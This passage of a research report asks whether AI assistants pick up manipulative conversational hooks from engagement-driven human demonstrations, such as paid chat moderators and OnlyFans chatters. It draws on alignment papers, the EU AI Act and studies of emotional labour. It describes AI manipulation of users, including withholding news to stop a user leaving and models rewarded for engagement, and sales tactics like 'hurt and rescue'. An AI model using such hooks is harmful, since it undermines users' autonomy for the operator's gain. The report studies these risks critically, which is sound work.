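# Do engagement-driven human demonstrations teach assistants manipulative conversational habits?

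## What does the claim say, and what counts as manipulation?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing. Some of that writing is conversation, and some conversation is written by workers who have a reason to keep the other person talking, such as chat moderators, who talk to a company's customers under invented identities. The worry is that a model that learns to imitate these workers will pick up manipulative habits along with their friendly tone.

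Suppose a user chatting with an assistant the evening before a job interview types "I have to go now". The assistant could reply "Good luck tomorrow, sleep well," or it could reply "Already? There's something about your interview I haven't told you yet." Both replies are friendly, but the second contains a hook, a message that gives a departing user a reason to stay. Here the reason is a withheld piece of news. Farewells in companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, are an obvious place to look for hooks. But any assistant could produce one, even if nobody at the developer asked for it, which raises the question of where the model might have learned it.

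### How an assistant gets its manner

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in web pages, books and code. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as cutting the last word from a sentence, giving the model the rest, and scoring its prediction of the missing word. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, a con artist's as easily as a nurse's, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

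Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives it a role. Developers collect demonstrations, example replies for the model to imitate, and train it further to reproduce them. For a conversation x and a demonstrated reply made up of the words y₁ to yₙ, training lowers this quantity, the loss:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each word given everything before it. The loss falls as the demonstrated reply becomes more probable. It doesn't depend on what the user did next, so if a demonstration contains a hook, making that hook more probable lowers the loss whether or not the hook kept anyone in the conversation.

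Preference training works on replies that the model writes itself. People rate or compare these replies, developers usually train a second model on those judgments to score new replies automatically, and the assistant learns to write replies that score well. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that this probably gives the model an incentive to win approval by any means that work, including manipulation. A company could also replace the ratings with a measure of engagement, such as messages sent or minutes spent. What the user does next then becomes a direct part of the training signal. In SFT, it can affect training only indirectly, for instance if the developer picks demonstrations from the conversations that lasted longest.

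Public documents don't show how many of today's demonstrations people still write. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models of 2025, in a passage reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" alongside data the company generated internally. That phrase could cover contractors who write replies or those who only rate them. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text (text that models write), prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning, and chats from users who allow it. It doesn't list human-written demonstrations, although its vague entry for private datasets from third parties could include some. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* mentions "substantial post-training", a term that covers everything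 after pre-training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists both synthetic data and human-generated text, which could mean old web pages or commissioned dialogue.

The EU requires these summaries, with the stated goal of making training data more transparent. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains this requirement and assesses the summaries unfavourably. Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, whose page *GPAI Training Transparency* reports vague and incomplete information and, on a preliminary count, 46 models for which no summary could be found. Both people and models clearly still supply some of the training data, but an outsider can't tell what percentage is human-written demonstrations.

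Switching to model-written demonstrations wouldn't settle the question, because the model writing them may have learned hooks from people and can pass them on. Kenton and colleagues warned in 2021 that models might accidentally be trained on other models' output, which developers now do deliberately.

### Four links, and some rival answers

The claim that engagement-driven demonstrations teach manipulation has four links:

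1. Pay that depends on keeping people talking changes how workers talk.
2. Their talk gets into the data that developers train on.
3. A model that learns from this data acquires the habit and uses it on new people.
4. Tests can detect the habit and tell it apart from ordinary warmth.

The habit exists only if the links about pay, data and learning all hold, and a fourth link, about tests, determines whether anyone detects it. Arguments like this are easy to overrate because each link can look likely on its own while the whole chain is unlikely. To illustrate with made-up figures, if each of the four links were 80% likely and independent of the others, the probability that all of them hold would be about 41%.

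A direct experiment would fine-tune two copies of one pre-trained model. One copy would be trained on conversations by workers whose pay depends on whether customers come back or keep paying, and the other on conversations by workers with a flat wage, matched for subject, length and friendliness. Researchers would then say goodbye to each model a few thousand times and count the hooks it uses to keep the user talking. No such experiment appears to have been published, so the case for and against the claim rests on indirect evidence about the separate links.

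Another possible explanation for a manipulative assistant is that training rewarded it for engagement. On this view, the model would learn to use hooks even if the demonstrations contained no manipulation, because hooks are rewarded. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see next online. A system that maximises engagement might do best by steering users into a long video series, which they then finish because of the time they have already spent on it. The system could learn this without a demonstration. If rewards are the main cause, removing manipulation from the demonstrations will achieve little.

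A less worried view is that warmth is a harmless style and the manipulation comes from something else. The company behind an app can put hidden instructions before every conversation, and these may tell the model to keep people chatting. Or the model may be playing a character, such as a jealous lover, who would naturally object to a goodbye. On this view, the attempts to keep the user talking should disappear without the instructions or the character, so finding them in a plain assistant would be evidence against it.

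The explanation from fictional characters is closer to imitation than it looks, though. Carroll and colleagues list novels among the sources of manipulative text in pre-training data, and add that manipulation can be too subtle to filter out. A model may therefore have been trained on many examples of people trying to keep a lover from leaving before it is trained on any paid chat. This makes the flat-wage copy in the experiment an important comparison. If it produces hooks as often as the model trained on retention-paid chat, then that model's hooks are little evidence that retention pay caused them.

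### A working definition of manipulation

Testing the claim requires a definition of manipulation, but philosophers have no agreed theory of it. Kenton and colleagues combine three accounts. On their definition, a language agent's message is manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the agent because the message did at least one of three things: bypassed their rational deliberation, left them in a faulty mental state such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion, or pressured them by attaching an unwelcome consequence to refusal. Their examples include flattery, guilt-tripping and a threat to stop talking.

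This definition is very broad. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body could qualify, and so could a joke that depends on a moment's false belief. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they would rather know about too many cases than too few. That is reasonable when looking for hazards, but it makes it harder to separate manipulation from warmth.

Carroll and colleagues sort existing definitions of manipulation by four ingredients instead of offering a single definition: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each ingredient is awkward to apply when an assistant has copied the manipulation from human demonstrations.

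Incentive is the oddest criterion. Kenton and colleagues require a benefit to the agent because they want to separate systematic manipulation from mere error, and they propose inferring that benefit from the agent's training objective. That works well for a model rewarded for engagement, but not for SFT. The SFT loss gives the model an incentive to produce the demonstrated hook and no incentive to make the user stay. Applied strictly, the definition would class a copied hook as an error, however many people it kept in the conversation. Carroll and colleagues object for this reason, arguing that when a model imitates manipulative data, the fault lies in the data, so an assessment has to cover the whole training setup. That seems right. The hook helped the worker earn more, and when the model repeats it, it benefits whoever profits from a longer conversation, usually the company.

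Intent is hard to ascribe to an imitator for a related reason. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about whether it has a mind. Several formal versions of this definition tend to require the system's utility function and its model of the world, but a language model doesn't have either written down anywhere. A more practical test, which they take from later work on what makes something an agent, is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If hooks stopped working and users left regardless, a model rewarded for engagement would stop using them after more training, while a pure imitator would keep producing them for as long as they stayed in its demonstrations.

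Even this distinction is not sharp. Some evidence suggests that language models represent the hidden states of the people who wrote the text, though Carroll and colleagues note that this is contested. If they do, a model might copy a worker's planning as well as the phrases, and use a hook only where the worker would have expected it to work, which would look a lot like intent from the outside. It is safer to leave intent out of the definition, as Kenton and colleagues do, and to treat evidence of planning as a separate and more worrying finding.

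Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. For Carroll and colleagues, manipulation probably requires it, because someone who notices the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Kenton and colleagues also count open pressure as manipulation. Their wider definition fits conversation better, since a guilt trip can work on people who recognize it. Consent still matters under this definition, because a user who asks for a story with a cliffhanger has agreed to the suspense.

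Judging harm requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Carroll and colleagues show that this comparison is hard to make, because people change anyway and many changes are good for them. One extra minute of chat is hardly harmful, but an hour every night may be, though the user may still value that time.

In this report, manipulation means influence that bypasses a person's reasoning and serves the influencer's aim. When the influencer is a model, that aim may come from its training reward, the people whose conversation it imitates, or the company that runs it. Manipulation doesn't have to be intended, covert or harmful, though covertness and harm make it worse.

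### Objective and effect in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5(1)(a), four conditions must all be met, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Someone must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

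The Commission interprets "purposefully" to cover techniques that objectively aim to steer people in a way that undermines their autonomy, even if no human intends the manipulation. Its first example is a system that learns manipulative techniques because its training data contain many instances of them, and the footnote cites Carroll and colleagues. Imitating training data is therefore no defence in itself. Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban, provided the company has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

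The words "objective or effect" are similarly broad. An objective may belong to the company or, implicitly, to the system. If nobody can show one, the effect is enough, as long as there is a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour. A regulator can therefore assess how a copied hook affects users without first settling what objective, if any, the model has.

Most hooks would fall outside the ban because of its harm requirement. The Commission gives two examples from companion apps. The ban is aimed at the kind of harm caused by an app that makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. It does not cover an app that uses a human-like manner to increase engagement, without other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. This is all interpretation, and in *Commission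 publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

### The two replies again

A warm sign-off such as "Good luck tomorrow, sleep well" is not manipulation under the working definition. It may make the user fonder of the assistant, which may bring them back next week, but it doesn't affect their decision to leave or attach any penalty to leaving.

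"There's something about your interview I haven't told you yet" does influence the user's decision whether to stay. It makes them suspect there is a reason to stay without giving one they could weigh, and they have to stay to find out. If there is no news, the reply is also deceptive, because it creates a false belief. The user can see the sentence but probably not its purpose, so it counts as manipulation even if the model copied it blindly. It would still almost certainly be lawful under Article 5, since one delayed bedtime is not significant harm.

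A small change of wording can determine whether a reply counts as manipulation. "Before you go, check the address, because the company has two offices" also delays the user for a moment, but it gives the information at once and leaves them free to act on it. A test that flagged every reply that prolongs a goodbye would wrongly flag this one. A test would also need many goodbyes to distinguish a habit, such as a hook in every third farewell, from a slip that happens once in ten thousand.

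## Who has been paid to keep users talking, and were their words used for training?

Michael Geoffrey Asia's *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (2025) is one of the most detailed accounts of chat moderation. Asia, a Kenyan worker, describes training as an air cargo agent in Nairobi, finding no work in aviation and taking a job labelling data at Sama, an outsourcing company. The pay was too low to live on, so he also became a chat moderator. He wrote his testimony for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which data workers document their own industry, and interviewed seven colleagues for it.

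Asia worked for a company called New Media Services, which described the job as involving "interactive and creative communication" with customers. In practice, he wrote intimate and often sexual messages under identities the company had invented. He typically had three to five of these identities open at once, and might pose as both a lesbian student from California and a gay man from Florida on the same day. Several moderators shared each profile across shifts, so he often took over a conversation that had been running for days, read back through it and continued as if he were the same person. The company required him to ask personal questions, remember the answers and make customers feel desired. This is emotional labour, which means displaying feelings as part of a paid job. He couldn't refuse or skip a conversation, and a non-disclosure agreement stopped him from telling his wife what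 he did.

He earned $0.05 a message, and each message had to reach a minimum length. The company also set mandatory targets for message volume, response time, user engagement and continuity. It could warn moderators who fell behind, give them fewer assignments or fire them.

A moderator paid per message loses nothing when a customer leaves if another is waiting. The targets for engagement and continuity probably gave Asia much of the missing incentive to keep each customer, because he could lose his work if he missed them. His income therefore depended on keeping people talking, though less directly than if he had earned a commission on renewed subscriptions.

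The job also exists outside Kenya. In a joint investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023), a 37-year-old man in London worked undercover as "Julie", a 26-year-old who, according to her profile, was looking for a regular fling. Together, the two accounts leave little doubt about the working arrangements, but it is much less clear what happened to the messages afterwards.

### What Asia knew and what he suspected

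Asia never found out where his messages went. He writes that the company recorded all of them and tracked which words and tone kept customers engaged. Some customers asked whether he was real, or asked questions that seemed designed to catch a bot. When he later read about AI companions, he concluded that the company was "probably using me to train these systems".

He also considered another possible explanation, that customers thought they had bought an AI girlfriend or boyfriend and that he was impersonating it. If he was training an AI companion, his words reached a model, but if he was impersonating one, there may have been no model at all.

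The evidence that these messages were used for training is thin. A company that pays by the message has to record and count messages anyway, and one that puts several writers on the same profile needs the full history. The platform also made moderators prove occasionally that they were human, which is equally consistent with collecting clean human text and with not wanting to pay five cents each for automated messages. On the project's web page, *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (2025), Asia reports that many moderators shared his belief. They presumably had about the same information he did, so their agreement adds little. The colleagues he quotes in the full testimony describe damage to their faith and relationships but offer no evidence about training.

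The suspicion is plausible, though, because logs like these would suit SFT very well. Each message comes with the conversation before it, a code for the moderator who wrote it, and whatever the customer did next, so a developer could easily pick out the replies that kept customers talking longest.

The summaries of Asia's testimony leave out much of his doubt. His own preface states as fact that his work included training AI companions, and the web page goes from "I began to suspect" to "became data" within a paragraph. Wilkins, in *AI “Companion Bots” Actually Run by Exploited Kenyans, Worker Claims*, writes that customers falsely believed they were talking to a chatbot, which Asia only wondered about. Koebler (2026) interviewed Asia in Nairobi and, in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, introduces him as the human labour behind AI sex bots. Anyone who reads only these versions will think both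 suspicions are established, but the body of the testimony supports them only as guesses.

### Ghostwriters on OnlyFans

On OnlyFans, subscribers pay creators, many of them porn performers, for pictures, videos and private messages. The site promises "authentic relationships", but many performers rely on "chatters" who answer in their name, as Reuters reported in *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don’t have to* (2024). Chatting with fans and selling them extra content brings many creators more than half of their revenue, according to Sternlicht (2024) in *AI is coming for the OnlyFans chat industry*, a newsletter for Fortune. The trade was still going in late 2026. *Meet the Kenyan Chatters Powering $7B OnlyFans industry*, a November report by Africa Uncensored listed on the reading site ponder, concerns Kenyans who pose as creators and persuade fans to spend more.

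Two journalists went undercover to see how chatters work. Peachey (2024), in *Sex workers, ‘chatters’ and the dark art of deception on OnlyFans*, obtained a 77-page agency manual. It instructed chatters to make the fan trust them more than anyone else in the world, and to keep him hoping he could still get "a real girlfriend". Brendan Koerner got a job as a chatter and wrote about it for Wired. *The labor market for OnlyFans chatters* (2024), a post on an economics blog, reproduces the article's headline, which describes the online girlfriend as a rotating cast of low-wage workers. In a passage that Longreads quotes, Koerner recalls that the smut was easy to write at first. For the tamer chats, he had his character offer to cook the subscriber a pasta dinner.

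A developer preparing such logs for training could filter out the explicit messages fairly easily, but the invitation to a pasta dinner would pass the filter because nothing in its wording distinguishes it from kindness.

By Sternlicht's account, chatters' own pay mostly doesn't depend on keeping fans. She reports that they earn about $3 an hour, working shifts of up to 12 hours, six days a week. She adds that they have little incentive to do more than the minimum, and often burn out and abandon their chats. People higher up earn the income that depends on fans staying. An account manager at one agency told Vice that she earns 15–25% off each of her creators. MEL Magazine found that agencies tend to describe their chat services in phrases such as "customer retention" and "increased engagement". Some agencies may pay chatters a commission too, so an hourly wage may not be the rule everywhere.

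An agency can pass on its incentive to keep users talking through a manual instead of a wage. This complicates both the claim under examination, which starts from the worker's pay, and the proposed experiment comparing retention-paid and flat-wage workers. If the flat-wage workers had a manual like the one Peachey received, they would probably write hooks too, and the comparison would show no effect of pay even though the retention incentive had shaped both sets of conversations.

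### Start-ups that trained on creators' chats

Kunal Anand, the founder of an OnlyFans chatbot called ChatPersona, told Sternlicht that top creators gave him a "goldmine" when they let him use their chats to train the bot. He had wanted a bot that knew "exactly how to sell" and could mimic a creator perfectly. Eight months after its launch, the company had more than 110 agencies as clients, some of which were buying another 10,000 chats every few days.

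Anand's remark is the nearest thing to direct evidence that engagement-driven talk has reached a model, but he is a founder describing his own product, and "trained on the top earners" is good advertising. The claim is probably true in some sense, since creators had an obvious reason to cooperate and the data would have been useful. But ChatPersona declined to answer questions about its models, and people in this business use "train" loosely. It could mean supervised fine-tuning on the chats, or it could mean pasting sample chats into the instructions of another company's model, which wouldn't change the model itself.

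The chats may have been written by the creators themselves or by hired chatters. Isla Moon, a creator who made $5 million in a year, told Sternlicht that fans value her account because they know they are talking to her personally. A creator like that profits from every sale, so she has a far stronger incentive than a chatter on $3 an hour. Other top accounts use chatters, and their logs would contain the chatters' words under the creator's name. Anand mentions only the creators' permission. Whoever wrote the messages, he was collecting them from the most successful accounts, which biases the data towards whatever keeps fans paying.

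FlirtFlow, a rival product from the US company NEO Agency, charges customers $1,000 to add a creator, a process Sternlicht describes as the company building a model from the creator over several days. NEO's chief executive, Luc Jaris, told Reuters that perhaps half of its roughly 70 creators use the software, along with dozens more at other agencies. FlirtFlow starts with small talk to find out where the fan lives, what his dog is called and why he hates his boss. Jaris explained the purpose by asking, "How are you supposed to get money out of him?" Good chatters do the same. FlirtFlow may have learned this from chat logs, or Jaris may have told it to do so. NEO also declined to discuss its models.

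A third product, Botly, uses the subscriber's question and the chat history to draft a reply for a person to edit or send. This doesn't require training on the old messages, which serve only as context. Botly's founder argues that having a person click to send the reply gets around OnlyFans' rule against AI-written chats, and the company said in 2024 that its technology was used in more than 100,000 chats a month. Newer logs from OnlyFans therefore mix human and machine writing, so a developer who trains on "creators' chats" today will partly be copying another model.

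### Companions built without paid writers

Newer products in this market seem to need chat logs less. IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Launches $9.99 AI Sex Twin* (2026) covers an October launch by a creator whose AI double sells personalised chats, pictures and video calls. According to KION, OhChat, a company that makes such doubles, asks a creator for 30 images and half an hour of conversation with a bot, then generates the double with Meta's language model. The creator has no paying fan to retain in that conversation, so if the double later tries to keep fans from leaving, the behaviour must come from the underlying model, OhChat's instructions or some other data.

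Clona, another maker of AI doubles, comes closer to imitation. 404 Media reports that its engineers and creators heavily fine-tune Meta's Llama model to reflect the personality of the person behind each double. The performer Riley Reid co-founded the company, so she presumably gains if her double holds people's attention. Neither fact shows that any of the training text came from conversations with paying fans.

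Small developers can also build their own features for drawing users back. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), Noé Campo describes Seewa AI, a companion site he built in three weeks. He can read every customer's conversations. If someone hasn't replied for several days, an automated system sends an email related to their last chat, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

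That is very close to FlirtFlow's small talk about the boss, but Campo mentions no chatters in describing his one-man operation. So a bot that sounds like a chatter hasn't necessarily learned from one. Anyone who wants people to come back can think of asking about their troubles. Minh Luong, who built a similar platform called OpenCharacter, told the Bureau that the impetus is to "just maximise engagement". Some companies do this without writers by rewarding the model directly for engagement, as the companion app Chai has done.

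### Project Omni

Meta's Project Omni involved paid workers and an explicit retention goal. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on internal documents from Alignerr, a data-labelling company helping Meta develop chatbots that message users first. The bots come from AI Studio, Meta's tool for custom characters. According to guidelines quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the project will "ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention". In one example, a film bot called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" wishes the user a harmonious day and asks about new favourite soundtracks.

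The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* reports that a Meta bot may message a user first only if the user has sent it at least five messages within 14 days. It may do so only once, and it stops if the user doesn't answer. Bots should also avoid controversial or emotional topics unless the user has raised them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025). Meta confirmed the test to TechCrunch, as heise's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* notes, and replied to the reports by saying that the user has to start the conversation and that the bot won't follow up a second time.

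A question about soundtracks is a mild hook. It gives an absent user a reason to come back, but it hardly counts as manipulation, because nothing is withheld and the user can ignore it without losing anything. Campo's email is worse because it includes a claim that something misses the customer.

The Decoder reports that Alignerr's freelancers used an internal Meta tool to "simulate and evaluate" the messages, and that reviewers checked whether the messages were relevant, friendly and within the rules. Most of that work is rating. "Simulate" might mean that the freelancers played the user to trigger a follow-up, in which case they wrote only the user's side of the conversation. Only Puppetry, a software vendor's blog, says they "review and refine" the messages. If they did rewrite the bots' messages, the corrected versions could have served as demonstrations. But Puppetry is paraphrasing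 another outlet's reporting, which is weak evidence, so it seems safer to assume that the contractors judged messages a model had written. Their judgments would then most naturally be used for preference training or testing, not imitation.

Engadget, The Decoder and SiliconANGLE also don't report any link between the contractors' pay and whether users came back. The guidelines did list user retention as a goal, much like the OnlyFans manual.

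A Meta spokesperson confirmed in general terms that contractors influence its training data, saying that the company works with them "to help improve training data quality" (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). The article is about people hired through Alignerr and another platform, Outlier, to review real users' chats. In that statement, the spokesperson doesn't mention Omni or explain how a reviewer's judgment changes the data.

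### How strong is the evidence that the words reached a model?

Sorted by the worker's pay and the use of the worker's words, the main cases look like this:

| Who wrote or reviewed the messages | Did their own pay depend on engagement? | Did their words train a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and other chat moderators | Yes, through pay per message and mandatory targets | Suspected |
| OnlyFans creators who answer fans themselves | Yes, through sales | Claimed by a vendor (ChatPersona) |
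| OnlyFans chatters on an hourly wage | No, though their agencies' income did | Claimed by a vendor, if the chats ChatPersona used were theirs |
| Alignerr contractors on Project Omni | No link reported | Reviewing is documented; use of their own wording is not |
| Developer of Seewa AI | Yes, through subscriptions | No claim that it did |

No case involves a worker whose pay depended on engagement and whose words are documented as training data. The closest is the creators who write their own messages, and the only evidence for it is a comment that one founder, Anand, made to a reporter in 2024. Even if Anand's claim is accurate, it concerns a bot that sells adult content to OnlyFans subscribers. None of these cases links such conversations to a general assistant like ChatGPT or Claude.

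*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September, based on leaked documents, that workers read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Nobody pays those users to keep a chat going. A chatter who pasted a fan's messages into ChatGPT for help with a reply could add some retention-driven talk to the prompts, but this is speculation, and it would be a tiny share of the chats from more than a billion users.

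A contract between a chat company and a model developer, or training records disclosed in a lawsuit, would settle the question for the companies involved. The public summaries of training data that the EU requires are too vague to help.

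## What does pay for warmth do to the way workers talk?

Chat moderation like Asia's is fairly new, but sociologists have studied paid friendliness for more than forty years. In the early 1980s Arlie Hochschild, an American sociologist, sat in on classes for trainee flight attendants at Delta Airlines, where a pilot told them that their smile was their biggest asset. *The Managed Heart* (Hochschild, 1983), the book that followed, introduced the term emotional labour, which covers both showing and hiding feelings at work. According to The Society Pages, the phrase has since become a catch-all for burdens that fall mostly on women, but this section is about paid work.

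### Warmth and menace to order

Hochschild starts from feeling rules, the shared expectations about what a person ought to feel in a given situation. Private life has many of these rules. In one of her examples, a bride is miserable on the way to the church, thinks this is meant to be the happiest day of her life, and orders herself to be happy. At work, the employer sets many of the rules and supervises how well people follow them.

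Workers can comply in two ways. In surface acting, a worker changes only her outward manner, for instance by smiling at a passenger who has just insulted her. In deep acting, she brings herself to feel the emotion, and the smile follows from it. Hochschild took the idea of deep acting from the Russian theatre director Konstantin Stanislavski, who had actors draw on remembered emotions and then behave as if an imagined situation were real.

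Delta taught its flight attendants to treat the cabin as their own living room and the passengers as personal guests. One recent graduate looked for her sister's eyes in a stranger's face, which made her want to do more for the stranger. Trainers suggested thinking of a rude passenger as a child who needs attention, because an adult has less right to be angry with a child. When these images didn't work, attendants used surface techniques, such as repeating the passenger's name. A United Airlines attendant remembered being trained to say "I know just how you feel", whether the problem was lost luggage, a late connection or a steak that had run out.

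Bill collectors have to be "nastier than natural", in Hochschild's phrase, whereas attendants have to be "nicer than natural". At the agency she visited, a new recruit received four albums of recorded model calls and was at a telephone within the hour. Collectors gave false names, talked fast to catch debtors off guard, and might hint that someone who hadn't paid was lazy or dishonest. "Can't you get madder than that?" one boss asked a novice. Collectors also did some deep acting, picturing debtors as loafers and cheats so that they wouldn't sympathize with them.

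The contrast between the two jobs suggests that employers can get warmth or menace as the business requires, though some of the contrast comes from selection. Hochschild thinks both jobs probably attract people with a suitable temperament. Airlines also screen for friendliness, and collectors who dislike the work soon quit.

Hochschild's evidence about pay is weaker. Delta paid its attendants a fixed wage, although one trainer told them "You're on your own commission". The trainers described a seat as the company's most perishable product and said that passengers had to be won back each time. Attendants learned this retention goal through instruction, as with the OnlyFans manual, and their wages didn't depend on it. In a footnote, Hochschild suggests that commission is especially good at promoting emotional labour, and that close supervision probably has the most effect where workers have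 no such stake. That is a reasonable guess, but she had no comparison group. She describes her method as pointing, illustrating and commenting, and she chose Delta because it made unusually heavy demands.

The book's closest example of direct payment for warmth is a 1982 campaign at six Winn-Dixie supermarkets in Florida. Cashiers pinned dollar bills to their uniforms, and customers were supposed to get a dollar if they didn't receive a friendly greeting and a sincere thank-you. One cashier told a customer that she didn't know why the company bothered, because she was "really friendly anyway". Hochschild points out that saying so is arguably part of the job.

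### Scripts for selling insurance

Companies can also prescribe what workers say. Robin Leidner, another American sociologist, did fieldwork at McDonald's and Combined Insurance in 1986 and 1987, published in 1993 as *Fast Food, Fast Talk*. She attended McDonald's training centre, Hamburger University, then worked behind a counter. At Combined, she sat in on training and accompanied agents on sales calls.

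The McDonald's routine was fairly light. Workers memorised the Six Steps of Window Service, called customers "guests" and had to be cheerful at all times while also being themselves. Combined went much further, as Leidner explained in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Service With a Scripted Smile*. Its trainees rehearsed their lines with set gestures, intonation and eye contact, and learned jokes to break the ice. According to the publisher's description of the book, they were also coached in how to stand and how to overcome a customer's resistance. They practised deep acting too, standing up several times a day to shout "I feel healthy! I feel happy! I feel terrific!" The company discouraged country music in case songs about infidelity made them less optimistic.

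Leidner argues that such scripts work because customers have to break the ordinary rules of conversation, and so be rude, to stop the salesperson from carrying on. A customer who gives the salesperson the benefit of the doubt often ends up, in her word, a "patsy". This comes close to the working definition of manipulation, because the customer keeps listening to avoid being rude, whatever the merits of the policy. Turn-by-turn analysis of recorded sales calls can test this explanation in more detail.

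She started out thinking that scripting was oppressive but came away with what she called a mixed view. McDonald's workers liked the routines because they made the job easier, and some found that a script protected them from unpleasant customers because the rudeness was aimed at the role rather than at them. Some customers prefer scripted pleasantness to none. Salespeople also have reason to like a script because it helps them control the customer and so make the sale.

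### Do workers say what they are taught to say?

Kakavelakis, Felstead and colleagues (2007), in *I am Quite a Genuine Person*, doubted that salespeople accept their scripts so readily. They studied a British chain of fitness clubs that they call The Gym. Two of the researchers joined a five-day course for new sales advisers, taped it, and took notes. The team interviewed all eight trainees at their clubs a couple of months later.

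The course included a technique called "hurt and rescue". The adviser draws out a customer's painful reason for wanting to get fit, such as weight gained after a pregnancy, repeats it until it hurts, and then offers membership as the solution. When a trainee mentioned that a customer had once burst into tears, the trainer took crying as a sign that the adviser had reached the right level. Advisers also learned to mirror a customer's posture and way of speaking, and to present only the two most expensive of the four memberships, whatever the customer needed. After dealing with an objection, they were taught to carry on as if the customer had already agreed to join.

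Almost none of the eight said they actively used these techniques back at their clubs. One thought it wrong to take something personal and "shove that back in their face" to get a signature. Others had practical objections. An adviser in Birmingham had tried offering the top membership, and people walked straight out.

This is encouraging, but nobody recorded the advisers at work, and most people would rather describe themselves to an interviewer as genuine than as ruthless. One adviser said that instead of mirroring customers, you "just react to them how they react to you", which sounds a lot like mirroring. The rewards for compliance were also poor. Advisers earned £12,000 a year plus £4 to £12 for each sale, and they said the team target that would have doubled their commission was impossible to reach. Kakavelakis and colleagues suggest that the poor rewards help explain the advisers'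 resistance, and contrast them with life insurance, where large commissions and prizes lead salespeople to police themselves. The study is therefore compatible with the idea that pay changes how workers talk, since both the incentives and the compliance were weak. It provides little evidence about retention in particular, because The Gym cared far more about signing up new members than about keeping old ones.

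Recorded calls are better evidence than recollection. For an Oxford doctoral thesis, Hultgren (2008), in *Linguistic Regulation and Interactional Reality*, compared real calls with the rules that agents were supposed to follow. She had 79 calls from a British insurer, Thistle, and 108 from a Danish mobile phone company, Mermaid. Leaving out calls where a rule didn't apply or the transcript was incomplete, her counts for some of the rules work out like this:

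| Rule | Company | Calls in which the agent followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Show empathy when the caller has a problem | Thistle | 16 of 19 |
| Say please and thank you | Thistle | 63 of 76 |
| Use the caller's name at least twice | Thistle | 44 of 73 |
| Make small talk | Thistle | 5 of 73 |
| End on a personal note, such as "have a nice trip" | Thistle | 3 of 73 |
| End on a personal note | Mermaid | 9 of 87 |
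| Ask permission before starting to sell | Mermaid | 4 of 70 |

Agents mostly sympathised when a caller gave them reason to, though 19 calls is a small sample. They dropped the optional friendliness. Hultgren suspects this was due to time pressure, since both companies wanted agents to get through calls quickly. One agent who had shortened his calls received a handwritten note praising a "massive reduction in handle time". At Thistle, agents who did check that a caller had understood often shortened a suggested line such as "Does that make sense now, Mr/Mrs Customer?" to "OK?"

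Chat moderators have the opposite incentive. Small talk takes up a call-centre agent's time, but it is part of the job for a moderator with a target for user engagement. If Hultgren is right about the time pressure, workers adjust their friendliness to whatever the company measures, which supports the link between pay and talk. But her thesis doesn't compare agents with different targets, so time pressure is a likely but untested explanation for the pattern.

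The last row of the table shows that workers' departures from the script did not always favor the caller. Mermaid told agents to ask the caller's permission before moving on to sales, and they almost never did. Hultgren argues that the question got in the way of building rapport, which agents were also told to do. Without the question, the call moves from help to a sales pitch with no obvious moment for the caller to decline.

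Supervision also affects how workers talk. Hultgren quotes an agent, interviewed by another researcher, who changed her accent and her words depending on whether her supervisor was listening. When she was sure nobody was listening, she was "really short with bad customers".

### Sellers who believe in what they sell

Sincere warmth can also be part of the problem, as it was in the job Polletta and Tufail (2016) studied in *Helping Without Caring*. Debt settlement firms offer to negotiate with a client's creditors for a share of the money. Their agents usually tell clients to stop paying their debts, which gives the firm leverage but damages the client's credit and can lead to legal action. Agents have to comfort people in financial trouble while selling them something that might make that trouble worse. The researchers interviewed 26 agents, negotiators and owners, and spent 29 hours observing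 two firms.

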